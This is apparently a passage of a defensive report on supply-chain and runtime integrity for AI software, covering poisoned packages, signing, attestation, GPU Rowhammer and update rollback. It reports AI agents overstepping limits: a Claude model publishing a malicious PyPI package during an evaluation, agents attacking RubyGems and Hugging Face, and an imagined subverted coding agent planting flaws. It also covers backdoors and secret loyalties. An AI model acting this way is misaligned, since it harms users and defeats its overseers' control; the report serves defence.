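Six weeks later the same kind of attack reached OpenAI through its employees' machines. On 11 May 2026 a criminal group published poisoned versions of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. The malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from the internal source code repositories they could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) discloses that those repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows applications, and also lists Android keys as affected. OpenAI announced the incident on 13 May but did not say how long the infection had lasted. Again it found no altered software and no misuse of the certificates, and it replaced them.

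Neither incident changed the software OpenAI's users were running, but in both, malicious code came close to a key that would have let an attacker sign a fake Codex as genuine. SANS Internet Storm Center recounts that on 18 May, a week after the TanStack attack, the same operator used credentials stolen from other victims to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, through its verified publisher account.

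### Publishing a file that the source never contained

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, two versions that Microsoft had not made, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, appeared on PyPI. In a notice of 25 November, Microsoft wrote that someone had uploaded them "without authorization" and that both contained code that steals credentials. Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* reports that Microsoft said the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the source repository, which the company had closed as a precaution and reopened on 30 November.

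The damage from the packages was easy to miss. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the malware sat in a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it infected even developers who installed the package and never used it. Agents built with the toolkit kept working because its real code came from a separate, genuine package.

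PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded a second, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's average of 287 an hour. That matches the first version's 31 minutes alone, and including the second version would bring the total to roughly 190. Withdrawing the first file did not end the attack, because the attacker could still publish. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted that, as of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got that access.

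A clean repository also did not mean a clean release in two attacks that StepSecurity analysed in October 2026. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to more than a hundred language model services. An attacker added a line to its build settings that copied malware into every ready-to-install file of version 1.107.0. That line is not in the public source for that version. In SubQuery, a toolkit for blockchain data, the attacker created a temporary branch (a parallel copy of the source) and rewrote the publishing workflow there. After a trial run, the new workflow built the package, deleted it and replaced it with a ready-made malicious one. The malicious package was on npm 33 minutes after the attacker's first commit, and the main branch never changed.

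### Where signatures and provenance records fell short

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. The build service creates it automatically, and it contains the file's hash, the repository, the commit and the workflow. Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for such records, requires the build service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

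Checking such records catches files that someone made elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token. The attacker who compromised durabletask in May used this method to bypass Microsoft's build. A user who required a record naming Microsoft's repository and workflow would have rejected all three versions the attacker uploaded. The same check would have worked against the Agent Framework attack if that attacker used the same method.

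Build provenance cannot catch an attacker who uses the vendor's own build to produce malicious packages. Kurmi (2026) describes how the TanStack attackers hijacked the short-lived identity tokens that GitHub issues to a running job, then published through the project's own pipeline. The poisoned packages carried valid Level 3 provenance records. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* reports 84 of them. The malicious AsyncAPI packages also came from the project's legitimate release workflow, which built them from commits that nobody at the project had approved.

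Tensorlake, another project in StepSecurity's October list, shows how little the record has to get wrong. An attacker pushed malicious files to its main branch on 7 October, and a day later the project's release workflow packaged them for npm with a valid record. Every entry in the record was true. The package really did come from that repository and that workflow. (Victims also had to clean up in an unusual order, because the malware deleted their files if they revoked the stolen GitHub token before removing it.)

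Signatures have the same limit. Eurasia Review describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which the vendor's own website distributed signed updates containing a backdoor. The Amazon Q release was also a genuine Amazon release.

Records are still very useful after an attack. Attackers poisoned four releases of the image-recognition library Ultralytics in December 2024, and PyPI (2024) reported that its staff and outside researchers could use the public records to work out how the malware had entered. LiteLLM's packages had no records, so nothing ties the October upload to a particular build.

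It is useful for a vendor checking its own dependencies to specify the repository, workflow and branch it expects each package to come from, because a valid build record from an unexpected branch is a warning sign. SubQuery's poisoned package, for example, came from a branch that existed for a couple of minutes.

### Fixed versions and a waiting period

The easiest control is to fix the exact version of every dependency and identify its files by hash. A lock file lists the hashes, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. Hashes are needed because a version number does not determine a file's contents. On PyPI, one release can hold several files, and until recently anyone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. The programmer Simon Willison relayed PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

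Fixed hashes would have kept the poisoned Agent Framework, LiteLLM and Axios versions out of any build whose lock file already listed the clean ones. Builds without fixed hashes can install a poisoned version even when the developer hasn't requested an update. For example, SubQuery's other packages depended on version 5.8.2 "or a compatible later one" of the shared library, so a fresh install could pick up the poisoned 5.8.3.

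OpenAI said one root cause of its March incident was that its signing workflow identified a reusable step by a floating tag, which the step's owner can move to new code at any time, instead of by the hash of a particular commit. Identifying the step by hash would still not have been enough if the step itself downloaded libraries without fixed versions, so everything that runs needs a fixed version. Hashes also don't protect a vendor when an attacker has changed the vendor's own source code, as happened at Amazon.

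A locked version does not receive security fixes, so developers must update the lock file from time to time. A poisoned version can get in during an update. A minimum package age guards against this by making the package manager ignore versions published too recently. OpenAI's signing workflow also lacked this setting in March.

SecurityWeek reported that the malicious Axios packages were live for a few hours, and version 1.14.1 lasted about three. A rule that builds wait 24 hours before installing a new version would have blocked it, because npm removed it about 21 hours before the wait would have ended. A four-hour wait would also have worked. Without such a rule, a job that fetches the newest version every hour would certainly have fetched the malicious one, and a job that does so once a day at a random time would have had a one in eight chance. If a company had ten daily jobs running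 at independent random times, the chance that at least one fetched it would have been 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74 per cent.

The other cases with known times fit the same pattern, apart from Amazon's.

| Poisoned release | Time available | Would a 24-hour rule have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84, July 2025 | About 2 days | No |
| Axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| durabletask 1.4.1, May 2026 | At most 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes |
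| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Under 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | 31 minutes | Yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November 2026 | About 8 minutes | Yes |

The waiting rule works only because others check new packages during the wait. Security firms scan releases as they appear, and three of them caught the Agent Framework packages. An attacker who knows about the rule can write code that stays harmless for longer than the waiting period. One component of the malware in LiteLLM could have done this, because it checked a file on GitHub every hour for instructions, and the attacker had left the file empty.

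The rule also has to apply to every machine that installs packages. OpenAI had begun to roll out a minimum package age after the Axios incident, but the two devices infected in May did not have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

A rule that bars builds from using library releases less than 24 hours old also delays security fixes, and attackers can spend that day studying a fix to find the flaw it repairs. A team that updates once a week usually notices no difference, but about one time in seven the fix will be less than a day old when the weekly update runs, and will wait another week. Even a one-day delay is serious when attackers are already exploiting the flaw on machines exposed to the internet.

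Vendors therefore need a way to make exceptions to the rule, but attackers will want to use it too, most obviously by labelling a poisoned release as an urgent fix. A sensible exception covers a single version, identified by its hash, requires a second person to review the changes, and expires once the version is old enough to satisfy the rule. The rule should always apply to the rest of the build.

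### Keeping signing keys away from downloaded code

OpenAI's March workflow downloaded code from the internet in a job that could also access the signing certificate. A vendor can split this work into two jobs. The first downloads the dependencies and builds the file without access to the certificate. The second has the certificate, downloads only the finished file, checks its hash and signs it. With this split, the malicious version of Axios would have run in a job without access to the certificate.

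In the May incident, the certificates were in source code repositories, where an infected laptop could reach them. To prevent this, a vendor can also keep its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files on request and never releases the key. Malware on an employee's laptop might still request a signature if the employee had that right, but it could not copy the key and use it for months afterwards.

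Separating signing from the build protects the signing key but not the file being signed. If malware alters the program during the build, the signing job will sign the altered program, as happened at SolarWinds in 2020.

Malware in a build can also obtain credentials that are not stored there. The Agent Framework malware tried to use the build machine's own identity to request new access tokens from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system with this ability "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords after an attack is not enough. He recommends installing dependencies from an internal copy of approved versions, deleting the build environment after each job, letting credentials expire within the hour, and blocking outbound connections to any address not on an approved list. Blocking those connections would probably have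 stopped the Agent Framework malware from sending the data it collected to the public web service it used. Short-lived credentials help less against attackers who are already inside the pipeline and can use them immediately, as in the TanStack attack.

### Several keys in different hands

A vendor can also require more than one signature on a release. Suppose a release needs signatures from any two of three key holders, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. The vendor can still publish updates if it loses one key. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems that Eurasia Review recommends as a foundation, supports separate signing roles of this kind.

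Using several signing keys adds little protection unless they are kept separately, so three keys in one repository would be little better than one. Two infected laptops exposed OpenAI's certificates for several operating systems because the same two people had access to all of them.

With such a scheme, a certificate stolen from OpenAI's signing job would not have let anyone forge an update. Apple already does something similar on the Mac through notarization, a separate approval from Apple that an application needs to run on macOS without a warning. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the exposed certificate, which is why it could give customers about a month to update before disabling the old versions.

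Requiring several signing keys would have helped Agent Framework less, because PyPI accepts a package from anyone with the right to upload it, and extra signatures help only users whose installer requires them. Signers also have to check the package before they sign, and the best check is for each key holder to build the program separately from the approved source and compare hashes. This would expose a change made in the build environment, as with LiteLLM. Many programs do not yet build identically on two machines, and making them do so takes a vendor considerable work.

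### Independent approval of each release

An independent approver is someone other than the author of a change who confirms that the vendor intends to publish the change and that the file to be released is the one the vendor approved. Amazon's staff found the Amazon Q instruction by reading the code two days after the release, and the same review before release would have stopped it. Approval would also have caught Tensorlake's malicious files, which reached the main branch without a pull request and stayed there for a day before the release.

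The vendor should enforce approval in the repository or registry settings, which a person with ordinary write access cannot change. An approval step written into a workflow is lost when an attacker rewrites the workflow, as the SubQuery attacker did, and it does not stop someone who uploads directly to the registry with a stolen token. StepSecurity describes one infected repository, in the October campaign that hit Uber's project, that had a setting requiring approval before workflows could run. The setting stopped both of the attacker's attempts to start the malicious workflow there, and it was the only control that StepSecurity saw working in that wave.

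Approval is also slow, and people get careless about it. The security consultant Adrian Sanabria told TechTarget that engineers risk approving strangers' changes blindly because the task is so common and dull. Eurasia Review proposes releasing routine maintenance automatically within limits agreed beforehand, and asking for separate approval for changes that expand what the software may do.

That is reasonable, but attackers describe their changes as routine. The commit that infected Uber's project was described as adding a security audit, and the one at Microsoft as switching a data converter. The vendor should define "routine" by things a program can check, such as whether a change touches a workflow, a settings file for a coding agent, a prompt or the list of dependencies. A human should review any change that does, whatever its description.

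### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent can now attack the release path without anyone directing it to a particular victim. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. During an evaluation of its hacking skills, a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. Anthropic later explained that the test's instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet.

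Willison pointed to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, in May 2026. An agent also made a malicious contribution to outside software during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. Many AI products get part of their base software from Hugging Face.

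Like a human attacker, an agent needs a token, an account, or a reviewer's approval. Anyone can open an account on PyPI and publish under an unused name, so that step requires no theft. The controls therefore work against agents as well, and a 24-hour waiting rule would have kept Anthropic's package off any machine that applied the rule during that first hour. However, agents can make more attempts. An agent can examine thousands of projects for a badly configured workflow or a token with overly broad permissions, so a small project can no longer rely on being overlooked.

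Vendors also run their own agents in the release path to fix bugs and prepare updates. Permission to propose changes does not include permission to publish them, so if an agent finds a way to publish a change, that change is as unauthorised as the edit that xAI blamed for Grok's replies. Eurasia Review notes that GitHub's safeguards for its Copilot agent separate the ability to propose code from the ability to approve and merge it. Vendors should apply the same separation to their publishing credentials, signing keys and any exceptions to their waiting rule, so that an agent asked to ship an urgent fix cannot exempt itself from the wait.

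## Checking what is running and recovering after a change

Release controls protect an update only until it reaches a machine. After that, the operator (the vendor, cloud company or customer running the machine) has to check whether the software in use is still what the vendor released. Checking the downloaded file's signature isn't enough, because someone could swap the file after the check or alter the program that does the checking. The usual solution is to start from hardware that is hard to alter and have each part check the next before running it.

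### From power-on to a running program

In verified boot, each piece of software checks the next before running it. The manufacturer fixes a small program and the hash of a public key in the processor. At power-on, this program checks the signature on the firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware checks the operating system's loader, the loader checks the core of the operating system, and the operating system checks the programs it starts. Secure boot on a laptop covers the step from firmware to loader.

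Verified boot stops an altered part from starting, but a remote operator also needs evidence of what did start. Measurement provides this evidence. Before each part runs, the previous part hashes it and passes the hash to a register inside the processor or a security chip. Software can't set this register to an arbitrary value because the chip always computes the new value as H(old value, hash of the part), where H is the hash function.

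After a machine loads firmware, a loader and an operating system with hashes F, L and K, the register holds H(H(H(0, F), L), K). Changing one byte of the loader changes this value, and no later program can restore the correct one, for the same reason that nobody can find a second file with a given hash. An operator who has the released versions of all three parts can compute the correct value in advance and compare it with the register.

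An old release with a known flaw also passes verified boot, unless the machine keeps a counter of the lowest version it will accept. Settings files and other data that programs rewrite have no single correct hash, so designers often leave them out of the measurements.

### Signed model files

The weights need a separate check because the serving program loads them after the machine has started. A large model usually consists of many files, including a configuration file and a tokenizer (the table used to split text into tokens). Altering one of the small files can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

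The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a signature format for such bundles in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The publisher signs a list of hashes, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. The list has one hash for every file in the bundle. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. The publisher can sign with a company certificate, with a bare key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account instead of a long-lived key.

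As with any signature, the operator has to know which publisher to expect. A successful check does not yet show how the publisher made the weights, but the foundation is working on adding the sources of the training data, the model version and the hardware used.

Operators should repeat the check each time the model loads, because someone with access to the storage could replace a file after the download. The check takes little time. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which a program can hash in 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second.

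### Attestation of the processor, the graphics chip and the weights

An attestation is a hardware-signed report of the software a machine has loaded. It lets a customer check a server that somebody else runs. Most current designs build on confidential computing, a feature of recent Intel and AMD server processors (Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP). The processor runs the customer's software in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypts that machine's memory, so the cloud company's administration software can't read or alter it.

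A language model does most of its computing on a graphics chip, or GPU, so the attestation has to cover the GPU too. By default the virtual machine doesn't trust the GPU. In *PAL\*M* (2026), a research design for attesting properties of large models, the virtual machine must first obtain a signed statement of the GPU's configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor's report and the GPU's report are combined. The customer's verifier requests a report and normally includes a fresh random number, so that an old report can't be reused. The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The verifier traces both signatures to the manufacturers and compares the measurements with the released versions. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after this check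 succeeds. From then on, the weights and the user's text stay protected in the processor's memory, in the GPU's memory and on the links between them.

Neither report automatically covers the weights, because they load after the virtual machine has started. One way to cover them is to put the publisher's public key, or a list of expected hashes, in the measured software. The loader then refuses weights that don't match, and a customer who has read the loader's code knows which weights it accepted. The vendor can also encrypt the stored weights and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes verification.

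According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A server with an exploitable flaw can therefore send the same attestation report before and after someone exploits it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute is the server system that handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple introduced it in 2024 and runs it on servers with its own chips. It is one of the few deployed AI services whose software outsiders can download and inspect.

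In Apple's system, the user's device checks the server. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, reproduced in a post on ComputerBase, the phone encrypts the key to each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can open it. A server running unlisted software can't decrypt the request, even in Apple's own data centre. Apple would also find it hard to run a special version for one targeted user, because phones accept only releases that appear in the log.

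Outsiders can examine the software releases recorded in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release's programs and starting them in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also has Ernst & Young audit its controls over the provisioning of these servers, and has published the report for the year to 30 April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Unlike an attestation, which describes one machine at one moment, such an audit assesses a company's procedures over a period.

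*Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Sentry in July 2026, describes a flaw in this design. The first program to run when a server starts has administrator rights. It fetches the server's configuration, then downloads and installs sealed bundles of software. Sentry's researcher Drinor Selmanaj found that this program did not check where the files in one type of archive would be written. An attacker who supplied the configuration could therefore write files into a folder that survived the restart into normal operation. A function that should have validated the configuration was empty, and the hash for each bundle was optional.

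Selmanaj used the flaw to send some of a test server's logs to a machine he controlled. The logs included details such as the timing and length of requests but not their text. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the altered and clean test servers looked the same in every attestation field he could inspect. He had planted settings files, which the measurements apparently did not cover. Nobody has reported an attack on live servers. Apple fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000.

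The case gives operators a reason to ask exactly which files an attestation covers, and to treat settings as part of the base software. It also supports publishing the software, since Selmanaj found the flaw with Apple's own research tools and could read the empty function in Apple's published source code.

### Forged reports

An attestation depends on a signing key inside the hardware, and in 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed how to steal one (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a device between a server's memory and its socket to record the traffic, and built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, and with it they could sign reports for machines that had no protection. They could also present a GPU report from a different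 computer as their own, and so passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads unprotected.

The attack works because the processor always produces the same encrypted result for the same data at the same address, so an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, to the same cause. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix this on existing processors.

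Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what these features protect against. But the cloud company usually owns the machines as well as running their administration software, so the customer trusts it as the owner while distrusting it as the administrator, as *AMD SEV-SNP* points out. This still makes sense against an outsider who has broken into the administration software, since that person can't reach the memory sockets, and a guarded data centre keeps most intruders away from them. It makes little sense when the suspect is the server's owner. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home as long as it sends a good report, and Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several such projects.

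The practical defence is to accept reports only from processors in known, secure places, which some of these networks have begun to do. Apple adopted a similar measure in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Apple does not own the hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but not change old ones. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key would not be enough to forge such an attestation, even if it came from a machine on the ledger.

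Mathematical proof could eventually replace some of this trust in hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for a computer to prove that a given output came from a given program and input. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation and does not depend on a secret inside a chip. Producing the proof takes much more work than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

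### Weights that change in memory

Even a correctly loaded model can change while it runs. Reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can flip a bit in a neighbouring row from 0 to 1 or back, an effect known as Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight vulnerable bits in the four sections of memory they tested.

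They then used these bits against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The attacker and the victim shared one GPU with error-correcting memory turned off. In each test the attacker made up to 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. Each attempt moved the model in memory so that the vulnerable bit fell on a different weight. Flipping a single bit cut the models' accuracy from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

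One bit can do so much damage because a 16-bit number uses five of its bits for scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four bits that Lin and colleagues tried were in this position. Flipping the other two changed a weight by 6 per cent at most and barely affected accuracy. The file on disk did not change during the attack, so its hash and signature would still have passed every check.

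Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stopped the attack. It stores a few extra bits with each piece of data so the hardware can repair any single flipped bit. It is off by default on the A6000, where it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

This defence lasted about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. At that rate, some small blocks of memory contain two flips, which ECC can detect but not repair. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one such error an hour, and each one forced the GPU to restart. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the computer that held the card, which would let an attacker change any software on that computer.

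The attack worked on all four cards tested from one NVIDIA generation of 2020–21, the A4000 to the A6000. It failed on the newer cards tested and on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type in the server GPUs that usually run large hosted models. The risk is therefore greatest for customers who run models on shared workstation cards. They should not let strangers run code on a GPU that holds an important model, even with ECC enabled. A sudden rise in corrected memory errors can reveal an attack, but the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

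A serving program can also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals and reload them if the result has changed. With an hourly check, users might receive altered answers for up to an hour. The check is useless against an attacker with administrator rights, who can change the program that runs it.

### Models on users' devices

Many phone apps include a small model that runs on the phone, for example to recognise objects in photographs. Someone who controls the phone, or who repackages the app and distributes the copy, can replace that model after the vendor releases it.

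Researchers have concentrated more on preventing theft of these models than on preventing such changes. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 2019 to 2025. Half of the proposed defences protected the vendor's intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack studies concerned it. Around a third of the attack studies dealt with inputs designed to fool the model, which none of the defence studies addressed. Isolating the model in protected hardware makes attacks harder, but several studies have bypassed it. An earlier survey discussed in the paper found that the smallest devices can run secure boot but lack the computing power for several stronger protections.

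The app's signature covers a model that ships inside the app, and the phone's operating system checks that signature at installation. Many apps download the model later, so the signature does not cover it. The app then has to verify the model file itself, preferably at every load, with a public key that is part of the signed app. This protects users whose phone and app are otherwise intact, but it cannot stop users who alter their own copy of the app. Having the app report the model's hash to the vendor does not help either, since an altered app can send the correct hash.

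### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash shows whether the weights have changed since the publisher signed them. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher signed weights that were already bad, and they will pass every later check as long as they stay unchanged.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, for example by making it less intelligent or slower, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a political slant to backdoors triggered by a particular phrase to what they call secret loyalties, in which a model works towards the attacker's aims without any trigger. Ordinary performance tests reveal most sabotage, and a model as badly damaged as those in GPUHammer would fail them immediately.

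Subversion is harder to detect because the model behaves normally almost all the time. If a backdoor affects one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts misses it about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90). A tester needs roughly 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and must then recognise it. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that no tester would think of, or require two conditions at once, such as a type of code and the name of a particular company.

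The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concludes that "the feasibility of tampering in practice has not been established." By "tampering" it means interference with a model's development that changes its later behaviour. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and some expect more capable models to hide more elaborate ones. Others expect security measures to prevent this.

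Banerjee and Aarne are more worried, and they have good evidence for simple backdoors. Besides the DeepSeek R1 case, they cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Secret loyalties are much less certain. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats narrow versions as feasible but leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act. A vendor should therefore plan for backdoors now, mainly by controlling its training data and who can change it, because checking the finished file comes too late.

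### Recovering after an unauthorised change

To contain the change, the operator first disconnects the affected machines, moves users to unaffected ones and pauses automatic updates, which could spread the change further. Staff should copy the disk and memory before restarting anything, because a restart erases changes that exist only in memory. They also need to estimate when the change happened, which must be after the last hash check that matched. An operator who verifies hashes every day therefore has to investigate one day, while one who checked only at installation may have to investigate months.

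Next, the operator should assume that the attacker has every password, token and signing key the affected machines could reach, revoke them all, and issue replacements from a clean computer. Missing one can let the attacker return, which may be how Microsoft's durabletask library came under attack twice. The operator should contain the affected machines first, because malware on a connected machine can steal the replacement keys too, and the Tensorlake malware deleted files when victims revoked a token too early. But if an attacker is using a key to publish, revoking it immediately is worth the risk. Revoking a signing key also affects genuine releases signed with it, so the vendor has to sign them again and give customers time to update.

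The operator can then restore the software from a known good copy whose hash was recorded before the change and which the affected machines could not overwrite. If the attacker had administrator rights, deleting the malicious file could leave other hidden changes in place, so the safe course is to rebuild the machine completely, starting with the firmware, and load the weights from signed files. A model poisoned during training has no good copy, so the vendor must return to an earlier model or train a new one. The operator also needs to check an older release, or an AI agent's saved state from the period of the attack, before restoring it, because the release may lack security fixes and the saved state may contain the attacker's instructions.

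Before users return, the operator should compare the system's behaviour with a record made before the attack. The record should include harmful requests that the system refused, actions that needed permission and prompts that the filters blocked. If the operator turns off random variation, identical weights and settings should give nearly identical answers, with small differences between machines. A mismatch often points to something that nobody restored, such as the standing instructions, but a backdoor could still be present even if the answers match.

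The last and slowest task is to trace the copies that people have already downloaded, because withdrawing a release only stops new downloads. Suppose a vendor's genuine version is 2.0, an attacker publishes 2.1, and the registry removes it an hour later. Anyone who installed 2.1 still has it, and their updater normally does nothing because the newest version on offer, 2.0, is older. The vendor has to publish a clean 2.2 to replace it. Even then, the update replaces only the package. It doesn't remove other programs that the malicious code installed or recover passwords that the code has already sent out.

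Copies also spread beyond the original downloads. If 200 machines downloaded version 2.1 and 20 of them were build servers that each supplied it to 50 others, the release reached 1,200 machines, but the registry's log shows only 200. A lock file that a developer updated during that hour will keep pinning the bad version by its hash, and a company's internal mirror may still supply it. The vendor should therefore publish the hashes of the bad files, the period when they were available and instructions for finding anything they left behind, and contact customers directly where it can.

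With a coding agent, the vendor also has to consider the code the agent wrote. Banerjee and Aarne describe an imagined attack in 2028 in which a subverted agent inserts subtle security flaws into its users' code for nine months before its developer notices. Replacing the agent would not remove the flaws. In their scenario, governments and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. A customer who records which version of an agent wrote each change can at least limit the search to the code from those months.

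## Preventing a return to older versions

An operator who restores an old release after an attack may bring back flaws that the vendor has since fixed. An attacker can do this on purpose. The old release still carries a valid signature, and its flaws are often public, because the vendor's notes describe what the next release fixed and anyone can compare the two releases to find the details.

Returning a system to an older version can make a short-lived break-in permanent. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how this works on a phone. The attacker first uses a flaw in the current system that gives them control only until the next restart. They install an older version of Android and restart the phone. They then use a known flaw in that version to install malware that survives restarts and can block updates.

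### Four attacks on updates

The Update Framework (TUF), whose separate signing roles help protect a vendor's keys, also aims to stop attacks that return software to an older version. It builds on the updater for the Tor anonymity software and on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), which presented the design, counts an attacker as successful if the updater installs, or leaves installed, anything other than the newest version.

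The Update Framework's *Security* page defines four attacks that can have this effect:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the client has already seen.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering files the client has already seen, so the client never learns that newer ones exist.
- In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the version numbers in the update system's records far above their current values. The client then mistakes every later genuine update for a rollback.
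- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker offers a combination of files that never existed together in the vendor's repository.

An ordinary signature check doesn't stop a rollback, freeze or mix-and-match attack, because every file can be genuine. A fast-forward attack requires a stolen key, since the version numbers are signed.

### What each role signs

The Update Framework (TUF) describes the vendor's files in small signed records called metadata and divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role lists the hash and size of every file the vendor approves. The snapshot role lists the current version number of each targets record. The timestamp role lists the version number and hash of the current snapshot, and an automated process re-signs the timestamp record at short intervals. The root role lists the keys for all four roles.

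Every record has a version number and an expiry date. The client stores the newest records it has accepted and rejects any that have a lower version number or have expired. The timestamp key has to stay online because a program uses it constantly, but the vendor should keep the keys for the other three roles offline. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can't approve a file.

The version numbers stop rollback attacks, the expiry dates expose freeze attacks, and the snapshot stops mix-and-match attacks. Suppose one team signs a filter program and another signs the program's list of blocked phrases. Without the snapshot, an attacker could pair the new program with last month's list, and both would have valid signatures. The snapshot includes the current version number of each team's records, so the client rejects the old list.

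A fast-forward attack is harder to undo because the client has already stored the false version numbers. If the genuine timestamp is at version 141 and an attacker uses a stolen key to sign version 2,000,000,000, the client will reject the genuine version 142. To recover, the vendor uses the root role to replace the timestamp and snapshot keys, and the client then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot. The attacker can't use this reset to bring back old timestamps or snapshots, because the new root record no longer lists the keys that signed them.

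A new root record needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, and its version number must be exactly one higher than the old record's. A device that was switched off while the root record went from version 3 to version 6 fetches versions 4, 5 and 6 in order, so the vendor must keep all of them available. Many update systems had no such procedure. Samuel and colleagues recount that after an intruder reached the signing server of the Linux distribution Fedora in 2008, Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which might have been stolen.

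### A safety filter at version 7

Suppose a device holds version 7 of a safety filter, and the vendor gives the targets and snapshot records the same version number as the filter. The vendor signs a new timestamp every morning, each valid for three days, and Monday's is version 140.

An attacker who controls the device's network connection offers filter 5 with its original records, including timestamp 90. All the signatures are valid, but 90 is below 140, so the device rejects the offer and reports a possible rollback attack. The attacker could try other combinations and steal some of the keys first.

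| Keys the attacker has stolen | What the attacker offers | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Timestamp 90, snapshot 5, targets 5 | Timestamp 90 is below 140 |
| None | Current records, but the file of filter 5 | The file's hash differs from the one in targets 7 |
| Timestamp | New timestamp 141 naming snapshot 5 | Snapshot 5 is below 7 |
| Timestamp and snapshot | New timestamp 141, new snapshot 8 listing targets 5 | Targets 5 is below 7 |

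An attacker who also had the targets key could approve filter 5 under a new version number, and the device would install it. Therefore, several separately held keys are especially valuable for the targets role.

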